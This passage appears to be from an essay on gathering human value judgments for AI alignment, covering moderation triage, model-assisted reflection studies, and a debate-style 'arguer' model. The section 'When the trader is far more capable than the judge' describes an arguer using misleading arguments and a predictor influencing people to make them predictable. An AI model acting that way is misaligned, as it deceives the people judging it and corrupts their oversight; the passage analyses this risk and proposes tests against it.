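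Models have had more success with quick decisions. *Venire*, the Reddit moderation system, picks which cases go to a panel. On a large set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, sending a third of the comments to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, where people applied one forum's actual rule, the system had to send 60 percent. A developer with a limited budget for human deliberation could likewise spend it on questions where a model predicts disagreement, plus a few random questions to catch the model's mistakes.

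### Helping people reflect

A developer can also have the person reflect with the model's help. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this in two studies. In the first, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples near its neighbours' orchards and said whether it behaved respectfully. A language model guessed what each person was paying attention to, suggested other things to consider, and prompted them to respond. It then used the conversation to predict their judgments of new scenes. In the second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

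The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average. In the first study, the model's predictions were 68 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent for a version that collected examples and explanations without the reflective dialogue. In the second study, the figures were 65 and 53 percent. However, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgments reached 79 percent in the second study. Dialogue was most useful when people disagreed about what a value meant and the system had few examples from each person.

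Several participants changed their definition of respect during the conversation, some because of the model's suggestions. Participants judged the test scenes after the dialogue, so the model may have predicted their judgments better partly because its suggestions had changed what they looked for. Blair and colleagues could test for this by having some people judge the scenes before any dialogue, or by having a second model suggest different considerations. If people's judgments depended on which model they had talked to, the dialogue would be shaping their values as well as drawing them out.

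Dialogue avoids the coin problem only if the model brings up the considerations that matter. It also takes each person 15 minutes, while a trained predictor could answer thousands of questions without taking up anyone's time. The developer could combine the two methods by having people reflect through dialogue on a random sample of questions, then using their answers to train and test the predictor.

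### When the trader is far more capable than the judge

Suppose the arguer has read everything about wolves and can predict how a particular resident will react to each sentence. Its reward depends on how far it moves the prediction, so it will use a misleading argument whenever that works better than a true one. Hubinger relies on the next argument to correct a misleading one, but this works only if the resident can follow the correction. If the misleading argument takes one paragraph and the correction takes 40 pages of statistics, she may settle on the wrong view however clever the next arguer is.

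The predictor can be accurate even when residents' judgments result from persuasion rather than their own thinking. If a persuasive model can get 95 percent of residents to say yes to almost anything, a prediction of 95 percent will be perfectly calibrated. Persuasion can also make predictions more accurate, because people who have all heard the same persuasive case are easier to predict than people who have thought for themselves. A predictor that plans ahead might therefore learn to influence people to make them more predictable, which is one reason Hubinger wants both models to be short-sighted.

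A developer can test whether the arguers affect the conclusions people reach by giving several groups of residents the same question but different arguers. Agreement between the groups would mean little if the arguers were copies of one model or had learned from similar data. In simulations by Jang and colleagues, AI groups that began unanimously in favour, evenly split or unanimously against ended with similar views on six of seven questions. They usually ended on the side that the model's simulated citizens had favoured in a survey, which suggests that the model's leanings decided the outcome.

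Questions of fact allow a more direct test. The developer can choose questions that experts have settled but residents cannot check themselves, then measure how often residents reach the right answer as the arguer becomes more capable. If they are right 85 percent of the time with a weak arguer and 70 percent with a strong one, the extra ability is misleading them. The developer has to repeat the test with each new model, because good results with a weaker arguer are little evidence that a stronger one won't mislead residents.

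Questions of value have no expert answer to compare with, so the park authority could follow the approach of *DeliberationBench* and compare residents who read a model's arguments with residents who attended ordinary hearings. If 90 percent of the first group approved of the wolves and only 60 percent of the second did, the model might have found better arguments or merely more persuasive ones. The authority could then have human witnesses present the model's main arguments to a third group and give other experts time to reply. If approval in that group stayed near 60 percent, the authority should not train a predictor on the first group's answers.
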